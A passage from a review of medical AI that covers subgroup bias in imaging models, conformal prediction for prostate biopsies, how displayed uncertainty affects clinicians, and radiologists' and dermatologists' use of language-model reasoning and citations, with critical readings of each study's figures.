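The conflict also appeared in the X-ray study. Among patients with a disease, the network was more likely to label women and young people healthy. Yet its "no finding" results were more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to differences in how common disease was, particularly among the young.

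The right measure of bias depends on how a hospital uses the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue for equal underdiagnosis rates across groups in triage, where a missed disease delays care. A doctor deciding whether to act on an alarm needs to know how often alarms are correct for similar patients. For the care-management score, Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration against health, because the hospital used the score to rank patients by need.

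### The same ranking and different errors

A model can have different error rates in two groups even if it distinguishes sick from healthy patients equally well in both. Suppose two sick patients in one group score 60 and 80 and two healthy ones score 20 and 40. In a second group everyone scores 15 points lower, so the sick patients score 45 and 65 and the healthy ones 5 and 25. Within each group, every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is 1. But a shared threshold of 50 catches both sick patients in the first group and only one in the second.

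Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that this pattern is common. They tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the median difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease.

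A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group without retraining the model, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several objections to this remedy. The hospital has to know each patient's group, and the boundaries of racial categories are unclear. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold reliably, and the number of thresholds grows quickly. Covering every combination of four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance would require 96. Equalising the rate of missed disease could also widen the gap in false alarms between groups.

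Some of the gap may come from how hospitals take the images or which patients they image. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter, who reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. They also cite Glocker's group, which found that some differences in error rates shrank when it resampled test patients to account for differences in age, race and disease rates.

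Rare diseases are harder still because a subgroup may include only a few cases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined rare findings on chest X-rays and reduced missed cases in some groups by taking thresholds into account, but many were still missed. The paper presents the method as a way to measure unfairness rather than a remedy ready for hospitals.

### Networks that recognise race

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can be trained to predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally assume they cannot do themselves. The networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from other hospitals, and as high as 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

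They then tested possible reasons. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55 and disease labels at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears, barely affected the networks' performance. A filter that left only fine detail also had little effect, even when radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

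The relevant information seems to be spread throughout the image. No region in the heat maps consistently accounted for the result. When the researchers covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. With only one ninth of an image, performance was usually nearly as good as with the whole image.

Networks do not predict race equally well from every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that they were less accurate on heart ultrasound videos and that their performance did not carry over well to another institution. The networks appeared to rely on other patient characteristics that differed between racial groups.

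A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. To look for a connection, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of disease models and tested how well each model's internal numbers could predict a patient's age, sex and race. Models that allowed better predictions also had larger gaps in error rates between patient groups. In models that detected fluid around the lungs, the correlation between how well race could be predicted and the size of the gap between racial groups was 0.71.

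This correlation doesn't prove that the models used race as a shortcut. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same racial pattern in false-positive rates when they built disease models on an untrained image-processing network with random weights, which had learned nothing about race or disease.

### Should race be an input?

Leaving race out did not prevent bias in the care-management score. Hiding race from a model that reads images may not be possible, since Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the information that reveals it. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, such as pulse and blood pressure.

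Adding race as an input would probably not have fixed the care-management score. Black and White patients with the same score already had almost the same costs, so race would have done little to improve the cost prediction. A model trained to predict the wrong label can be biased whether or not race is an input.

When the label is sound, there is a better case for including a demographic characteristic that directly affects the disease, such as sex for breast cancer. Yang and colleagues, who give this example, think a model should rely on such a characteristic only as much as its causal effect justifies. Race usually affects disease indirectly, for instance through income, and the connection varies between places and over time.

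Suppose a lung disease is twice as common in one racial group because more of its members live near a polluted road. A model with race as an input could correctly estimate the average risk for each group. But it would overestimate the risk for members of that group who live elsewhere and underestimate it for people of other groups who live near the road. Using air pollution as an input instead would make the estimates more accurate for both, if the hospital had the data.

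Auditing a model for racial bias requires data on race, even if the model can work without it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that imaging datasets include patients' self-reported race where possible, so that researchers can check for unequal performance.

### Corrections that failed at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues also tested whether corrections made at one hospital would work at others. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, using ordinary training and five alternatives. Some alternatives gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a patient's group from the first network's internal numbers, while the first is trained to prevent this.

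In Boston, several methods worked well. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had underdiagnosis rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults, and the best corrections nearly closed this gap with little loss of AUC. In models that looked for any abnormality, however, smaller gaps in error rates went with larger gaps in calibration, another conflict between two fairness measures.

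A model's fairness on X-rays from Boston did not reliably predict its fairness on X-rays from other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. Accuracy carried over much more consistently.

An uncorrected model trained at Stanford wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, so a hospital that relied on the developer's fairness figures would have missed the gap.

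Models that retained the least demographic information tended to be fairest at new hospitals, and adversarial training had the best average result of the methods tested. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap on data from the original hospital worked less well. These are averages over 42 settings, so a hospital still has to test the model on its own patients.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) found that altering training images improved fairness and made race harder for AI to detect. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies and found no significant difference in how much the AUC varied across age and sex groups.

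### Pathology slides and skin tone

Bias also appears in AI models that analyze tissue slides, where pathologists do not expect to see a patient's race either. *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* (Caruso, 2025) reports that a Harvard team tested four models on slides from 20 types of cancer and found that they performed unequally between groups in about 29% of tasks. For example, the models had more trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men.

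Small numbers of training slides explained only part of the problem. Some cancers were also less common in certain groups, so the models had fewer examples of them from those groups to learn from. The models may also have identified cancers by signs of particular mutations, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rare.

The team's correction, FAIR-Path, trains a model to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by around 88%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best case. Larger models trained on more varied data may also help. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* (2024) describes a study in which such models partly reduced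 the disparities.

In skin images, the difference between groups is visible, but training data often contain few people with dark skin. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a study in which software outlined lesions much less accurately on dark skin than on light skin. The problem is also hard to measure, because researchers usually classify skin by the six-level Fitzpatrick scale. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that this scale was not designed as a general scale of skin tone and that comparative studies have questioned its reliability for this purpose.

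*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) used heat maps to correct a melanoma classifier. The software makes heat maps for each training image and checks whether they stay the same after a tiny change to the image. It uses the maps to separate the lesion from the surrounding skin, repaints that skin in a different tone, and retrains the classifier on the altered images. Errors caused by background changes fell by a factor of nearly four, with no loss of accuracy.

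Here the correction used an explanation method, but only to locate the lesion. Attia and Mukherjee found that the benefit came from varying the background, not from using realistic skin tones. Their external test on dark skin had only 100 images. Repainting the background also leaves the lesion as it looked on the original, usually light, skin, so a classifier cannot learn from it that inflammation which looks red on light skin may look purple, brown or grey on dark skin.

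### What explanations add to a subgroup audit

A subgroup audit compares a model's errors across groups of patients. It can reveal unequal performance without explaining the model, as it did for the chest X-ray and pathology models. Explanations may then help developers find the cause, if the explanation method can reveal that kind of cause.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) used an explanation to help rule out a possible cause of bias. The researchers tested whether a model that used the text of pathology reports to identify where a cancer began relied on information about race. They found little overlap between the internal features that mattered for identifying the cancer site and those that mattered for predicting race. Removing the shared features changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in the three largest racial groups. Results varied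 more for smaller groups, so the check was least informative for those patients.

When a system is made of several programs, auditors have more places to look for bias. *DUCX* (2026) examined chest X-ray agents, in which a language model calls on other software to analyse an image. It divided unequal results into those that arose from the tools, from the way the agent moved between them, and from the language model's reasoning. Developers can use such a breakdown to decide which part to repair.

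Audits also need enough patients. If a model detects disease in 80% of 37 patients, the true rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower. Even if the model works equally well for everyone, chance will produce a gap between the best and worst groups, and that gap tends to grow as the auditor compares more groups. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared each gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce.

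An audit can also fail if the labels it treats as the truth are biased. In the large X-ray collections, software extracts most labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in Black patients, a network that learns to do the same will appear correct, just as the care-management score would have appeared unbiased if checked against costs. To find the bias, researchers need evidence that does not depend on the original reading, such as a later scan, a biopsy or a new reading by several radiologists.

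## Quantified uncertainty in the AI reading of prostate biopsies

Most AI systems give an answer for every prostate biopsy slide, however unusual, whereas a pathologist who cannot tell whether a biopsy contains cancer can ask a colleague. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tried to make an AI system flag uncertain predictions. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. When the set contains both "benign" and "cancer", the slide goes to a pathologist.

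The slides came from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. Olsson and colleagues trained the AI on 6,951 biopsies. Thirty neural networks learned to tell benign patches of tissue from cancerous ones, and another 30 learned to recognise the growth patterns that determine a cancer's grade. A boosted-tree model combined their outputs into a probability of cancer and a grade from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. The researchers set aside 837 biopsies for calibration and tested the system on 3,059 others.

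### From scores to a set of answers

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Developers train the model on one part of their labelled data and hold out the rest as a calibration set.

Each calibration slide then gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. If that probability was 90%, the score is 0.1. A high score means the model was badly wrong.

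Next they choose an error rate α and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new slide, the software calculates the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and keeps every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration slides with these invented scores: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.65 and 0.90. The hospital accepts an error rate of 10%, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.65, so a diagnosis stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.35.

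| New slide | Benign | Low-grade cancer | High-grade cancer | Set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Benign |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Low-grade or high-grade cancer |
| C | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | None |

Slide B clearly contains cancer, but the model cannot determine the grade. An empty set, as for slide C, means that no diagnosis fits well enough, often because the slide is unlike those used to develop the model.

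The true diagnosis of a new slide also has a score, which is still unknown. If the new slide comes from the same source as the 19 calibration slides, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when all 20 scores are sorted. In 18 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, which guarantees a probability of 18/20, or 90%, that the set contains the true diagnosis. In general, the probability lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

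The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger, less useful prediction sets. It does require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration slides and the new slide is equally likely.

### One missed cancer and 175 referrals

Olsson and colleagues calibrated benign and cancerous slides separately, so that the chosen error rate would apply to each. They set the confidence level at 99.9% and began with 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training slides.

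| Result for 794 biopsies | AI alone | With conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 780 | 618 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 14 | 1 |
| Undecided, for a pathologist to read | 0 | 175 |

Without conformal prediction, the AI missed ten cancers and reported four that were not there. With it, the AI missed one cancer, and pathologists would have to read 22% of the slides. The paper compares the system's error rate of 0.1% with a rate of 2% reported for pathologists, but the system's rate is one error in 794 slides, with every undecided slide counted as a success. The system gave a definite answer for 619 slides and was wrong about one of them, or 0.16%.

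The confidence level of 99.9% is also higher than the calibration set can support. The standard formula requires at least 999 calibration slides of each class, and Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign and 366 cancerous ones. With so few, every prediction set would contain both diagnoses under that formula. Their version apparently ruled out cancer whenever a slide looked less like cancer than any of the 366 calibration cancers. The chance that a new cancer does so is at most 1 in 367, so the theory guarantees about 99.7%. One error in 794 slides is compatible with either confidence level.

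Grading was much harder. The AI alone gave the wrong grade to a third of the 354 cancers, judged against one experienced pathologist.

| Result for 354 cancers | AI alone | 67% confidence | 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade, correct | 237 | 174 | 132 |
| Wrong | 117 | 98 | 62 |
| Several grades, including the true one | 0 | 72 | 153 |
| No grade | 0 | 10 | 7 |

An empty prediction set counts as an error because it does not contain the true grade. Including empty sets, the error rate was 31% at 67% confidence and 19% at 80% confidence, within the allowed 33% and 20%. But at 80% confidence, nearly half the cancers did not receive a single predicted grade.

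A set of two neighbouring grades can still be a reasonable answer, because pathologists often disagree. When 23 specialists graded another 87 biopsies, the sets built at 80% confidence contained 83% of their individual votes. Sets with more than one grade typically had two.

### Unfamiliar scanners and rare tissue

Olsson and colleagues scanned 449 biopsies on two makes of scanner. When they trained the system on images from one scanner, the guarantee held for new images from that scanner but failed for images of the same biopsies from the other. It also failed on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and on 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway.

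A hospital could check for such a failure with a small number of slides before relying on the system. A statistical test that compared new results with those from the calibration set needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the two new laboratories. The test would not identify the cause of the failure.

The last test used 179 biopsies with rare cancers or harmless tissue that resembles cancer. The AI alone was wrong about 44 of them. With conformal prediction, it was wrong about three, right about 33 and referred the other 143, or 80%, without a definite answer. It referred all the harmless lookalikes except two samples of Cowper's glands, a normal tissue, which it called cancer. The referrals prevented most of the mistakes, but three errors in 179 is 1.7%, or 17 times the rate the system was supposed to allow.

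### Who the average leaves out

The basic guarantee is an average over all patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an example in which 95% of patients are White and 5% are Black. Sets that contain the true diagnosis for 92% of White patients and 62% of Black patients would still meet a 90% guarantee. In their test on images of seven skin conditions, the sets contained the true diagnosis too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

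One remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately. Olsson and colleagues used it for their diagnostic classes, but it did not protect rare tissue types, which had no calibration group of their own. Every extra group also needs its own labelled patients. Calibrating on 200 patients for each of the 96 combinations of race, sex, age and insurance in the earlier threshold example would take 19,200 patients. Another remedy, adaptive prediction sets, adds diagnoses, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a calibrated threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend it because the simpler score tends to fail on difficult groups, but the sets are larger on average. No method can guarantee the rate for each individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

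Giving every group the same coverage can make outcomes less equal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave paid volunteers sets of possible answers to help them with three classification tasks. The sets improved accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others, and the gap widened when every group had the same coverage. Equalising coverage requires larger sets for groups the model classifies less accurately, and larger sets help people less. The researchers recommend equalising the size of the sets instead. The volunteers were not clinicians, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a hospital.

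The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital typically calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. When they calibrated on ten images, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that contained the true answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, none did. According to a formula in the same paper, a hospital that calibrates on 19 slides, as in the example above, has about an 8% chance of setting a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of its future patients.

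Recalibration can restore the guarantee after a change of hospital or scanner. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on slides from three clinics, and the guarantee failed at two others until they recalibrated on 1,000 local images. Each new site has to have its own images labelled. The guarantee can also fail when the images look the same but a disease becomes more or less common. If the hospital knows the new frequencies, it can reweight its old calibration set to match.

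### Single answers and severe mistakes

With only two possible diagnoses, a prediction set can contain one, both or neither, and a pathologist who gets a set with both learns only that the AI is unsure. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that very different systems can meet the same 90% guarantee. One might give only the correct diagnosis for 80% of patients, only the wrong one for 10% and both for the other 10%. Another might give both diagnoses for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the other 10%, so it would be wrong whenever it gave a single diagnosis.

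They therefore object to using single-answer sets to identify reliable predictions, and cite the prostate study as an example. Single answers are usually more accurate, but only because the network was more confident about them, and a developer could select the most confident predictions directly. Selective classification does this by finding a confidence threshold above which the AI's answers are guaranteed, with a chosen probability, to reach a chosen accuracy. Guaranteeing high accuracy requires many calibration images. For the tumour slides, 10,000 images supported a higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did.

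This criticism applies less to the prostate system than to one calibrated on all slides together. Cancers had their own calibration, so the guarantee limits how many of them the system can call benign. It doesn't limit the share of benign results that are wrong, which also depends on how common cancer is and how many slides the system refers. In the main test, one of the 316 slides the system called benign contained cancer.

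Ordinary conformal prediction also treats all mistakes alike, although missing an aggressive cancer is worse than choosing a neighbouring grade. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a variant that limits only errors leading to severely wrong actions. In tests on three kinds of medical image, the variant could support a 5% limit for two of them and a 1% limit for none, because there were too few severe cases. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%, researchers need 59 severe cases without an error, and for 1% they need 299. Testing several claims at once raises these numbers.

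### Noisy data and too little data

Conformal prediction can use the output of any model, so developers can combine it with other ways of measuring uncertainty. One is to train an ensemble of separate networks, like the groups of 30 in the prostate system, and use the spread of their answers to indicate how uncertain the prediction is. A Bayesian neural network stores a range of plausible values for each weight, so repeated predictions for the same slide differ. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with an ordinary network by repeating the prediction many times and switching off different random parts each time.

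Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, reviews the training and computation that methods of estimating uncertainty require. An ensemble requires training and running many networks, and Bayesian networks often have to be trained from scratch. Dropout avoids the extra training but still requires running the network repeatedly for each image. None of these methods provides a guarantee like that of conformal prediction. Mehrtens and colleagues cite comparisons in which such methods did not consistently outperform the plain confidence of a single network.

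Their advantage is that they can help separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a smudged slide or a borderline grade, and more training slides will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more slides of the right kind would reduce it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the total can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the average probability of cancer across the networks. It splits exactly into two parts:

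p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability from network i. The average reflects noise, and the variance reflects disagreement between the networks. In a hypothetical ensemble of four networks, two slides can have the same total uncertainty, one mainly because of noise and the other mainly because the networks disagree.

| Slide | Probabilities of cancer | p | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
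|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rare tissue | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A conformal set based on the average probability would be the same for both slides. But a technician might fix the first problem by rescanning the slide, while the second needs a specialist and, later, more training examples.

Networks trained on the same slides can make the same mistake on an unfamiliar slide, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. Fan therefore lists a third kind, distributional uncertainty, for inputs unlike the training data. The sepsis alarm COMPOSER deals with this kind by withholding scores for unusual patients.

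In practice the causes overlap. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) tested another AI on archived routine samples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the reference pathologist was 0.86 in both datasets when benign samples were included, but only 0.71 and 0.68 for cancers alone. The AI's answers were most scattered for grade 3, ranging from 2 to 5. Pathologists also find the boundaries around this grade difficult, which suggests noise. But Olsson and colleagues had only 263 training slides of grade 3, or 4% of the total, and their AI on its own got 61% of such cancers wrong, so a lack of data may have contributed to its errors.

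### Sending uncertain cases to a person

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a larger test of referral, in breast screening. The Dutch study used 41,469 past mammogram examinations, half to set thresholds and half to evaluate them. The AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. The strategy used the AI's result alone when uncertainty was low, and two radiologists' readings otherwise.

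| | Two radiologists for every examination | Radiologists only when the AI is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 62% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The uncertainty measure identified the harder cases, since the AI's AUC was 0.96 for certain results and 0.87 for uncertain ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the AI would save less work in clinics that see many of them. It would also make 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

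Both this study and the prostate study assume that doctors will read referred cases as well as they normally do. Olsson and colleagues assumed expert accuracy on every referred slide when they estimated that the AI and pathologists together would reach an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the AI alone. This assumption may not hold, because in the experiment that hid doubtful predictions about respiratory failure, clinicians missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) also reports that clinicians rated cases as harder when the AI deferred to them. A pathologist reading a referred slide has no other predictions to distract them, but might still start to expect every referred slide to be difficult.

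### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

When an AI shows a measure of its uncertainty, the clinician still decides every case. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with 30 pharmacists, who checked whether photographs of filled pill bottles matched the prescribed drug. Half received only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a chart of 50 predictions made with dropout, in which a wide spread meant high uncertainty. Everyone also did 100 checks without AI. The table shows how often the pharmacists decided correctly.

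| Situation | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI accepts it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty caught more wrong drugs but also rejected more right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower than with plain advice. That may be worthwhile, because a needless second check takes time but a wrong drug can injure someone. But there is limited evidence that showing uncertainty protects against the most dangerous advice, where the AI accepts a wrong drug. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions (23 correct out of 30 compared with 25).

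In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI-drawn outlines on spinal scans with and without a display of uncertainty. With the display, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and the average review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. Neither result measures whether they noticed more errors in the outlines.

Sets of answers have also helped people with tasks outside medicine. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The varying size of the conformal sets apparently gave them useful information about how certain the model was.

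*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set to make a decision is not well defined. With a calibrated probability, a doctor can weigh the chance of cancer against the harm of treating or waiting. But the set "benign or cancer" could mean a 5% chance of cancer or a 50% chance, which may call for different decisions.

A planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, will test whether uncertainty estimates help clinicians handle misleading AI predictions. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, about 100 clinicians will diagnose patients who have chest pain or breathlessness, with and without seeing 95% intervals around the AI's probabilities. Half the predictions will be deliberately misleading. The trial had not started recruiting when UCSF posted the description.

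### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

Fan proposes combining explanation with uncertainty in "explainable uncertainty estimation." Ordinary explanations give reasons for a prediction but do not show how reliable the prediction is, while a confidence figure does not explain why the prediction is uncertain. Fan thinks a surgeon may care more about what causes the uncertainty, such as too few similar patients or a fault in the image, than about how large it is.

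The prostate system refers slides to a pathologist without giving a reason. If it gave one, the laboratory might rescan a blurred image, recalibrate for an unfamiliar scanner or send a rare tissue type to a specialist. For a borderline grade, the pathologist might report both grades. Fan asks for this kind of guidance and for explanations that clinicians can understand, trace to a source and help to design.

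Fan's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment with clinicians. Fan acknowledges that there is no established way to evaluate explanations of uncertainty, since the usual measures test whether the probabilities are accurate but not whether anyone can use them. An explanation can also be plausible without reflecting the actual source of the uncertainty. If the software attributes its uncertainty to a blurred image when the real cause is an unfamiliar laboratory, the pathologist will order a new scan and the problem will remain. Fan expects language models to be harder still, because they answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of diagnoses.

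## Language models that give reasons for a diagnosis

A language model can answer a medical question in ordinary prose and write out its intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning resembles what a colleague might say, and a doctor can compare each step with the patient's scan or chart. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chain of thought helps radiologists make better diagnoses.

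### One diagnosis, five diagnoses or a chain of thought

In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 patients, making 2,020 assessments. For each patient, they saw a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed in a diagnosis. One randomly chosen group worked without advice. The other three groups saw advice from the language model GPT-4, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

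| Advice | GPT-4's own score | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first diagnosis) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses, whether the explanation was sound or faulty. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought also scored 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group.

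Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a single diagnosis. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%), which suggests that they weren't checking it closely.

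GPT-4 also diagnosed one more patient correctly when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a single diagnosis, which could by itself account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The researchers repeated the comparison using only patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format. Radiologists were then correct 90% of the time with a single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the chain of thought, and the chain of thought had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues note that this restriction removes the patients for whom the advice made the most difference, and radiologists still did better with the chain of thought in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The experiment is good evidence for asking a model to reason before it advises a doctor, but weaker evidence that the doctor benefits from reading the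 reasoning.

The results may not hold for newer models. The radiologists took part in late 2025, but the advice they received came from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which was far less capable than the best models of 2026. Spitzer and colleagues think a list could work better with a more accurate model. They suspect that listing five diagnoses gave radiologists the impression that no others were possible.

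A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI might have made that mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions, with brief reasons, in only some of them. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched them in 56% of consultations with visible suggestions and 39% with hidden ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but because doctors often made the same mistakes without seeing the suggestions, counting every match as "wrong advice followed" can greatly exaggerate automation bias. Overall, showing the suggestions raised the share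 of consultations with the right diagnosis in the doctor's top three from 62% to 75%.

### When the answer comes with citations

Some language models search a library of documents before answering and cite what they find, so the reader can check the answer against a source independent of the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built one such system, CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports.

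Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

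| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting an answer that has a supportive source is sensible on average. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the three found a supportive source and 66% of the time when they did not. But trusting sources this way led physicians to give up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions where a source seemed to support a wrong one.

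Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show how well they would have done with CORA's answers alone. The comparison also depends on the physicians' own judgements. Chanda and colleagues told them to rate the sources without considering whether the answer was right, but a physician already persuaded by an answer may rate its source more highly.

People who use such a system at work may not open the sources. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to check it. Physicians in the CORA study, who had to rate the sources, judged only 61% of them supportive.

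### Lay people and family doctors

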